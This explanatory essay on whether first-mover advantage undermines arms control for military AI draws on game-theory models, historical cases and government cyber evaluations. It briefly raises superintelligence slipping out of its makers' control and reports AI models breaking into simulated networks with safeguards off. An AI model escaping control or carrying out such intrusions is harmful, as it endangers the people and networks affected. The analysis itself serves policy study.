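# First-mover advantage and the feasibility of cooperative governance for military AI

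## What do first-mover advantage and arms control mean?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to targeting, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. First-mover advantage is the extra benefit a state gets from developing or fielding a capability before its rivals. Two rivals that agreed to limit military AI could save money and lower the danger of war, yet each may expect to gain by going ahead while the other holds back.

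The idea that enemies can have common interests predates military AI. *The Future of Arms Control* treats military preparation as an activity from which potential enemies can both gain or both lose. States have sometimes acted on these common interests. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists avoiding a costly naval race as a main motive behind the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The study also calls arms control the exception, because rivals are least able to trust each other when they most need to.

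Arms control faces two obstacles that are easily confused. A government may want the lead for its own sake, or it may be willing to hold back but arm anyway because it cannot verify that its rival is holding back too. Inspections can help with the second problem, but they do much less to restrain a government that thinks the lead is worth getting caught for.

### What armed forces use AI for

Decision support is software that gathers and sorts information so that commanders can decide faster. The US military's best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence reports and speeds up targeting. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited Maven with helping American forces strike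 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure measures the size of the campaign, not Maven's contribution to it. The system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), so a rule against "using Maven" would affect that work as well as targeting.

An autonomous weapon picks its own final target. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article, explains why Ukrainian investigators think nobody was steering. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, none of the group of about six was transmitting, and each type of wreckage contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and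 the software then picks a target there, such as propane tanks. The evidence comes from one side in the war, though reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. Nvidia does not sell the part in Russia, but it is available on resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Ukraine is testing its own systems in Crimea.

US Army Cyber Command is building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents practice in an isolated test environment, human operators check their work and retrain them, and over time the command lets them work inside the Army's own network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Most of this work is defensive, but the armed forces are also trying to deploy agents that hack adversaries, according to military documents cited in *The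 Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Others are already attacking with such tools, and Google reported that one was used in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

### Four things people call first-mover advantage

People use "first-mover advantage" to mean developing a capability first, fielding it widely first, striking first in a crisis, or holding a lead that rivals cannot undo. A state can do any one of these without the others.

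Suppose Aldmark's laboratories produce a program that finds submarines in sonar recordings, two years before Brenn's do. Aldmark's engineers learn where the program fails, and they can start hiding their own submarines from the version Brenn will build. But Aldmark's navy is short of money and never installs the program, so developing it first brings no other advantage. Aldmark's ships are no better equipped, an attack would go no better than before, and Brenn catches up after two years.

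Now suppose the program plans supply convoys, and its inventors in Aldmark publish it. Brenn's army installs it in every brigade within a year, while Aldmark's army is still debating procurement. Brenn didn't invent the program, but it fielded it first, and its troops run out of fuel less often. Better supply helps a defender as much as an attacker, so Brenn has no new reason to shoot first. Aldmark can install the same program at any time.

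A state has a first-strike advantage if it has a better chance of winning a war by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. It can have this advantage without being ahead of its rival in anything. For example, if two states field the same attack drones on the same day, in equal numbers, and park them in the open, whichever launches first destroys the other's drones on the ground. Both states therefore have a first-strike advantage. The gain from striking first may not last if the side that lost its drones can build more.

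A decisive advantage is a lead that rivals cannot undo because it is large enough for its holder to impose its will before they can catch up or respond. The holder need not have moved first. For example, Brenn might invent and field AI air defenses years before Aldmark, but Aldmark might then overtake it permanently because it owns the only factories that make the best chips. If Aldmark would then win any war regardless of who struck first, it has a decisive advantage but no first-strike advantage.

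The remedies differ accordingly. A ban on testing new drones slows a race to develop them but leaves drones already parked in the open vulnerable to attack. Moving those drones into shelters removes the reward for a surprise attack without requiring either state to give up any AI.

### Arms control and its neighbors

Arms control is an agreement, formal or tacit, between states to limit the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use nearly the same definition and sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which the limit applies:

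- Limits on development aim to keep states away from the technology behind a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual example.
- Limits on possession leave the technology alone but forbid states to make or stockpile the weapon, as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do.
- Limits on quantity let states have the weapon up to a ceiling. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms, worked this way.
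- Limits on use govern what armed forces may do with a weapon in war. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it.

States could make four different agreements about drones like those at Zaporizhzhia: not to train software to pick targets, not to own drones that carry such software, to limit how many they own, or not to launch them at cities. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, but they think states could prohibit particular uses.

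Such a bargain need not be a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre found that whether restraint lasted depended little on its legal status and greatly on fear of retaliation in kind. Sources disagree about whether one state can practice arms control alone. *Arms Control and Arms Race* treats that as a contradiction in terms, whereas Lamberth and Scharre count Germany's recall of its sawback bayonet in the First World War. Germany acted alone, but CNAS recounts that it did so after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found carrying one, so the recall looks much like a response to the other side.

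Arms control need not mean fewer weapons either. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects definitions from the field's founding years. The best known, by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, starts from the interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of arming, and limiting the violence if war comes. Henry Kissinger wanted each side to have retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy, which could require building more weapons. Donald Brennan proposed that the controls should remove more danger than they create, which still seems a good test.

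Taken literally, Schelling and Halperin's account of arms control would cover a telephone line between two headquarters, but it helps to treat such steps separately, as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. If Aldmark warns Brenn a day before each drone exercise, Brenn is less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack, and Aldmark can still own as many drones as it likes. Cooperative governance is the wider set of joint rules and practices, which includes arms control, confidence-building measures and shared norms about how armed forces should behave. Diplomatic usage is looser. *Arms Control and Disarmament* notes that the United Nations uses "disarmament" for everything from small confidence-building steps to the abolition of all arms.

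Verification means using intelligence, inspections or technical means to find out whether the other side is keeping an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, while under the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services. States often resist close monitoring because the information that proves their compliance may also show a rival where they are weak.

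### The security dilemma and two games

States that don't want to attack anyone can still end up arming against each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation, which is that the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so both arm. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended.

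Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the problem. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. By arming, Aldmark gets ahead if Brenn holds back and avoids falling behind if Brenn arms. Brenn reasons the same way, so both arm and end up poorer and no safer. Jervis noted that a rational player who plays this game only once will always defect, which here means arming. Cooperation becomes possible if the two sides face each other repeatedly with no end in view, because each can punish the other later for defecting now.

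In a coordination game, each side does best by doing what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. Jervis uses Rousseau's example of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. Since they all prefer stag, a hunter leaves only if he suspects that someone else is about to, and if he voices that suspicion, the others start to suspect that he will leave.

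The same build-up of arms can therefore have different causes. If Aldmark and Brenn are in a stag hunt, each may need only good evidence that the other is holding back to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, Aldmark might treat that evidence as a chance to pull ahead, so an agreement would need penalties or a future that both sides want to protect.

A state's willingness to hold back depends heavily on how badly it would suffer if its rival did not. Americans disagreed about this when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Officials can also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway toward the Persian–Afghan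 border, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favored building. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the competition in military AI is not an arms race, though politicians and journalists often call it one. Heather Roff had rejected the phrase before him. Scharre argues that AI is not a weapon and that most of its uses have nothing to do with war. He also argues that the spending does not fit the definition political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979, which is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, driven by their rivalry. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. Scharre compares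 this with an estimate of $5 billion for American military research on AI in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

That estimate is now old, and some AI budgets have risen sharply since. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that US Cyber Command requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. This increase does not refute Scharre, because Wallace's test concerns both rivals' total military spending and this is one small item in one country's budget. Scharre also grants that other scholars set different thresholds, or none, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

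Scharre instead sees a security dilemma, and the harm he fears from it does not depend on military budgets. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how American forces would respond if a rival handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more just to keep up, until fighting moved too fast for leaders to control, without either side gaining an advantage. Scharre is willing to call that an arms race in the biological sense, like the one between predator and prey.

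Scharre also argues that commanders who believe they are in a race will be more willing to skip tests on AI systems, whether or not the race is real. Schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

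## How large and how lasting is a lead in military AI?

Developers who skip tests to field a system sooner, as the Osprey's did, give up some safety to save time. How worthwhile that is depends on what they gain by being first. Britain built the first dreadnought battleship and the first true aircraft carrier, but its rivals gained on it both times. AI could turn out differently, because it may speed up its own development and because an armed force can copy software onto thousands of machines at once. The evidence so far suggests that most leads in military AI will be short, and that a long one is most likely if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI.

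### What it takes to copy an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that a state's ability to copy a new way of fighting depends on its money and its ability to reorganize. He called this adoption-capacity theory. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and on whether companies already sell the underlying technology. Reorganizing is hard if the innovation changes what an armed force sees as its main job, or if it threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

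An expensive innovation favors rich states, and the inventor keeps its lead only until another rich state pays for a copy. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganization, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. An innovation that requires a lot of reorganization can instead favor newcomers, because established forces have more to unlearn. For example, Al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing, while older groups with proven methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. An innovation that is cheap and fits easily into what armies already do spreads quickly and widely.

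Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. One of his examples shows that access to a technology may give a country little advantage by itself. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe could get railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct an army quickly. Its advantage lasted until other armies reorganized to do the same.

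### Dreadnoughts and aircraft carriers

HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, so it outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's own.

Suppose Aldmark has 40 old battleships and Brenn has 20, so Brenn would have to build 20 more to catch up. If Aldmark then launches a ship that can beat any of the old ones, the old ships hardly matter, and Brenn needs only one ship of the new kind to catch up.

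According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's summary of Horowitz's account, Germany started behind Britain in dreadnoughts but then gained on it because Germany had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. Germany's first dreadnought entered service in 1909, three years after Britain's, and the first American ones followed in 1910. Delaying its own dreadnought might not have helped Britain for long, since the US Navy was already designing similar battleships in 1905.

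Britain stayed ahead of Germany by building more dreadnoughts, which it would have had to do whichever country built the first one. Britain won the battleship race, as Skold (2023) recounts in *The Race with No Finish Line*, but the two countries still went to war.

The aircraft carrier was harder to copy. Britain had the first one in 1918, but the Royal Navy, the best in the world at fighting with battleships, valued carriers mainly for planes that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan each put their first carrier into service in 1922. They had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could attack on its own, as a mobile airfield.

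Rivals had aircraft carriers within four years, but few states learned to fight with them. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. A navy has to launch and land planes while coordinating with the rest of its fleet, and it can't buy that skill along with the ship. Most states didn't try and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers, which shows that a lead can shrink without anyone copying it.

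The United States could end up in Britain's position with AI. Horowitz suggests that swarms of cheap, networked drones might make expensive ships and aircraft vulnerable, and the US military has more to lose from that than any other. It has also been slow to adopt drones that would displace pilots. It declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and the Navy chose instead to buy a refueling drone that supports crewed jets. Project Maven, the program to analyze drone video with AI, met less resistance because it didn't replace any senior officers.

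### What electricity did for armies

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which they think people miss when they compare it with battleships and carriers. Such technologies keep improving, have uses across the whole economy, and bring their full benefits only when people change other things to suit them. A factory owner who bought an electric motor, for instance, gained most after redesigning the machines and the floor around it.

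Armed forces took decades to benefit from electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its radio network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Many of the gains came from outside the armed forces. Electric power made mass production possible, and American factories turned out more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War.

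An early invention was of little use to a country without a strong electrical industry. In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in combat, and its electric mines had damaged two British ships half a century earlier. But it had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked people trained to encrypt messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 men. Britain, by contrast, could draw on a large pool of civilian engineers.

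Russia was poorer than Britain overall, which alone might explain the gap. Ding and Dafoe checked this by looking at submarines, which needed only a narrow group of specialists. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. Russia's weak electrical industry is therefore the more likely explanation, though this is only one case.

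Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about who will gain from AI. Horowitz expected that if companies drive the technology, it will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can't adopt AI through a single purchase, just as it couldn't electrify by buying one dynamo, and that countries with a broad base of engineers will pull further ahead. The disagreement matters most for countries without much of an AI industry. The United States and China both have substantial AI industries, so both views imply that neither country should expect a long lead over the other just from inventing something first.

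AI's main military effects now seem likely to arrive sooner than Ding and Dafoe suggested. They compared AI with electricity and concluded that these effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The number of people using Maven doubled between January and September 2026, and an army can install software much faster than it can rewire a fleet. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity than older ones. Still, more users do not necessarily make an army better at fighting, and the slow part of adopting electricity was getting people to change how they worked.

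### Why AI might be different

Past predictions of a wonder weapon, a single new capability so strong that rivals have no answer to it, have a poor record. Some people now expect AI to produce one, such as a system that could find every missile submarine at sea or break into all of a rival's command networks at once. In the 1890s, writers expected electric rays that would revolutionize warfare, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought an electrical weapon would bring world peace. Ding and Dafoe note that electricity mostly gave armies better communications, lighting and control of their guns.

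The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but this did not give it a decisive advantage. It had few bombs at first, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or from building its own bomb with the help of stolen designs. To give a greater advantage, an AI wonder weapon would have to be more usable than the bomb or harder to steal.

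Software might spread through an armed force much faster than any earlier weapon. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, and copies cost almost nothing. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew itself could look the same from outside and differ only in its software. A state with such software could therefore upgrade drones it already owned instead of waiting years for new ones. But a rival that stole the software could install it just as quickly.

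The most serious argument for a lasting lead is that AI may speed up its own development. Normally a follower catches up because it can imitate the leader, hire its people and avoid its mistakes. But if the leader's AI does much of the research, a country with a six-month lead could progress faster during those months, leaving the follower further behind. In 2018 Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to lock in its position before others caught up. Experts still disagree about what would happen if one did. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, discusses whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

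### RAND's simulations of a runaway lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, computing hardware and, in some versions, capital.

Each gap tends to shrink as the follower imitates and invests, but the gaps can also feed one another. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use yields experience that makes the AI better. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the lead grows if

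β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λs are the rates at which the technology gap and the usage gap would change on their own, and both are negative because the gaps would shrink.

Suppose both gaps would shrink by about 20 percent a year, so that each λ is −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, far more than 0.04, and the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks to the follower. If β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, their product is 0.005, less than 0.04, and the lead fades. If AI improves itself strongly enough to make λx positive, the technology gap widens on its own and the leader pulls away whatever the values of β and ρ.

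Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Sytsma drew the remaining values at random from wide ranges, because nobody knows what most of them will be.

In about 51 percent of the runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. In about 21 percent, the system was stable and the lead tended to fade. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer at the end. Hundredfold gaps were more common with a longer head start, rising from 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast capital. But the share of runs in which the lead faded stayed near 20 percent throughout, so the length of the head start mostly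 affected how far ahead the leader got, not whether it pulled away.

Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and those runs took about 10 years on average to get there. In nearly all the others, the leader spent its extra income on more hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more. These runs took longer, and the follower had a better chance of changing the outcome. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its construction of hardware. A medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but only 6 percent of the runs with it.

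The 51 percent figure depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability that one country will dominate. The value that determines whether AI improves itself was equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI was self-improving from the start in about five of every eight runs. Someone who thought self-improvement unlikely could choose a different range and get far fewer runaway leads. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably, and it leaves out alliances and political responses.

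Sytsma also states that the model measures economic dominance, not the power to coerce. Economic dominance can lead to that power. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land, according to CNAS (2021). But this shift took more than a century, and none of the countries that Europeans conquered had nuclear weapons. A country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still deter an attack if it could destroy the rival's cities.

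### How far behind are the followers?

Measurements of AI models give some idea of how quickly rivals catch up. The best evidence concerns hacking, one of the military uses where a new model could make a difference soonest. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared the most capable closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An armed force without its own AI laboratory could use an open-weight model, so the gap between the two kinds of model indicates how long a published capability stays out of its reach.

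In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. A long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the older closed models.

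A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal when models improve this quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability were doubling in length every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Length is the time a human expert would need. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind could handle tasks only about 35 to 55 percent as long as the leader's.

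The gap between the top companies has sometimes been smaller. The AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models date from April 2026. Both companies are American, so this is little evidence of how long the United States might stay ahead of China. The institute also warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not show whether open-weight models will match these two models' unusually large jump.

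By December, newer models had improved sharply again. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts took five months to build it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

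The conditions favored the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter least for military purposes, because a government that built its own hacking model would have no reason to leave them on. The lack of a security team matters more, because an important military network would have people looking for intruders.

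GPT-6 Astra also did less well against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A new generation of models can therefore be much better than the last without giving its owner access to every system.

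A lead in hacking could also help the defense. A state with the best model can search its own software for flaws and fix them before rivals have a model that can find them. An attacker risks revealing a flaw each time it uses one, and needs another once the victim fixes it. A state might do a lot of damage in the months before its rivals caught up, but it would have to keep finding new flaws to stay ahead.

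### Countermeasures in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how an opponent can reduce an advantage without copying it. In 2023, Russian jamming sharply reduced the accuracy of the American GPS-guided shells that Ukraine was firing. Both sides also jam the radio links used to steer small drones, and both have responded with drones that are steered through a fiber-optic cable or guide themselves on the final approach to the target.

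AI guidance is thus partly a countermeasure to jamming. The drones that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so there was no radio link to jam. But defenders can still use the nets, guns and interceptor drones they already had for piloted drones, since these work whether or not anyone is steering. They can also try to fool the drone's camera with decoys or camouflage. It's unclear how well these defenses work against drones that choose their own targets, or how long drone makers need to get around them. It seems clear that neither side can keep the hardware to itself, since Russia got the Nvidia computers that those drones carried.

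### Which leads might last?

Leads look shortest where armed forces use much the same software as companies. Image recognition, translation, and planning for supplies and repairs have large civilian markets, so a rival can often buy, download or imitate what it needs. But armed forces must also protect this software against jamming, hacking and deception, which civilian users worry about less. The first state to do this well may keep its lead somewhat longer.

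Horowitz saw more room for a lasting lead in battle management software, which coordinates many units at machine speed. This software has no close civilian equivalent, and rivals can't easily see how it works. Using it would also require new training and routes to promotion, so it might resemble carrier warfare, where rivals could copy the equipment long before they could copy the skill. The first state to write the software may not be the one that gains most. A rival that cannot match the system might still be able to disrupt the communications it relies on.

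AI that improves itself would probably give the longest lead, but that lead is also the hardest to predict. The lead would depend on how much of the research AI can do, how quickly rivals could steal or reproduce the results, and whether shortages of chips or electricity slowed the leader down. Even a very large lead in AI research would not be a decisive military advantage until the leader had turned it into military capabilities that could overcome its rivals' forces, including their nuclear weapons.

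Public tests also leave out whatever governments keep secret, so a gap of 4 to 7 months between published models is not a measure of how far apart the American and Chinese armed forces are. Either military could be further ahead than it appears, or could have excellent software that its officers have not learned to use.

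## When does the hope of a lead defeat restraint?

Governments must decide whether to race before they know how long a lead would last. Their choice depends on what they expect to gain by winning, how much danger they think a race would add, and what they expect their rival to do. Simple models of this choice help show what would have to be true for restraint to work, although most concern AGI or superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) and none describes a particular weapon. In the simplest model, the hope of a lead defeats restraint outright if the extra chance of winning is worth more than the harm that racing does to both sides. If the harm is greater, restraint is possible but can still fail for lack of trust.

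### The RAND race game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the problem to one choice. Two states decide once, at the same moment, how to develop AGI. Each can keep to its normal pace or speed up by putting less effort into reducing risks. One of them is certain to get AGI first, so a state that holds back in this game is being careful and has not given AGI up. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

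- A is the payoff to the first mover, the state that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the second mover, which can still adopt AGI later.
- x is the chance that a state that holds back beats one that races. It is less than 0.5. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the harm that both states suffer if either one races. It could come from AGI that nobody can control, from people who use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction, or from a war between great powers.

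Suppose Brenn holds back. If Aldmark does too, it can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If Aldmark races, it wins with probability 1 − x but suffers the harm, so it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Racing therefore changes Aldmark's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The part before the harm is the key quantity:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The quantity g is the extra chance of winning that a state gets by racing, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. When Brenn is careful, Aldmark gains by racing only if g is greater than c.

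Now suppose Brenn races. The harm will come whatever Aldmark does, so c does not affect Aldmark's choice, and Aldmark gains g by racing too. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing. If g exceeds c, racing is also the best reply to restraint, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds g, the best reply to restraint is restraint, and they are in a coordination game.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Racing against a careful rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so g = 0.2 × 80 = 16. The payoffs for a harm of 10 and a harm of 25 are:

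| Choices | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Aldmark races, Brenn holds back | Aldmark 66, Brenn 34 | Aldmark 51, Brenn 19 |
| Brenn races, Aldmark holds back | Aldmark 34, Brenn 66 | Aldmark 19, Brenn 51 |
| Both race | 50 each | 35 each |

When the harm is 10, Aldmark does better by racing whatever Brenn does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if Brenn is careful, and 50 instead of 34 if Brenn races. Brenn faces the same choice, so both race and get 50, though both would have got 60 by being careful. When the harm is 25, racing against a careful rival brings only 51, so neither state wants to race first.

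In the game, restraint can also become easier without AI becoming any more dangerous, if a lead is shorter or racing improves the odds less. If Brenn could copy most of what Aldmark had built within a few months, B might be 60 instead of 20. Then g would fall to 8, and a harm of 10 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If racing barely improved the odds, with x = 0.45, g would be only 4 even with the original payoffs.

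### How much trust restraint takes

A coordination game does not guarantee restraint, because a state that holds back alone does worst of all. The payoffs above show how confident it would need to be. If Brenn holds back, Aldmark gains c − g by holding back too. If Brenn races, Aldmark loses g by holding back. Let q be the probability that Brenn holds back. Aldmark should then hold back if

q(c − g) > (1 − q)g, which simplifies to q > g/c

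With g = 16 and c = 25, the threshold is 0.64, so Aldmark should race if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Brenn will hold back. If the harm c were 100, a 16 percent chance would be enough for Aldmark to hold back too. If the harm were 10, the threshold would be 1.6, which is higher than any probability, so Aldmark would race even if it were certain that Brenn would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from racing supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. An AI that powerful would also threaten the state that built it. Rivals might attack before it was finished, its makers might lose control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government.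 A rational government would therefore prefer that nobody build it. In RAND's terms, they assume that c is much larger than g. They conclude that even highly imperfect inspections could give states enough confidence to hold back.

Restraint could still fail, as the paper's own example shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will then build superintelligence despite the danger. The argument for restraint is also weaker for ordinary military AI. An army that automates its supply planning gets a modest benefit and does not put its own country's survival at risk, so the reasoning that makes c enormous does not apply.

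Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes nearly the opposite, that even an enormous shared danger will not slow a race. Suppose AGI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other state, deployment costs 10, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 100. The state that deploys can expect 25 − 50 − 10 = −35, while a state that waits as its rival deploys can expect −50, so deploying is better by 15. If the catastrophe cost 200, the payoffs would be −85 and −100, and the gap would still be 15.

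Tan and RAND disagree less than it seems. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that a state that waits will not stop its rival from deploying. The same is true in RAND's game when Brenn races, and there too the harm no longer affects the choice. If both states waited, neither would lose anything, so the case for waiting depends on whether the rival would also wait.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. RAND's game leaves out this effect because both states choose at the same moment. If Brenn would race only because Aldmark's program frightened it, Aldmark is choosing between both states holding back and both racing, and it should hold back even when g is greater than c.

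### A race that lasts for years

States can also change course as they go. Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI and the race continues. While it continues, each state earns smaller benefits from ordinary progress: C per round if both hold back, D if both race, and F for a state that races while the other holds back. Suppose the two states agree to hold back, and each will race for good if the other ever cheats. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Rearranged, the report's condition for the agreement to hold is

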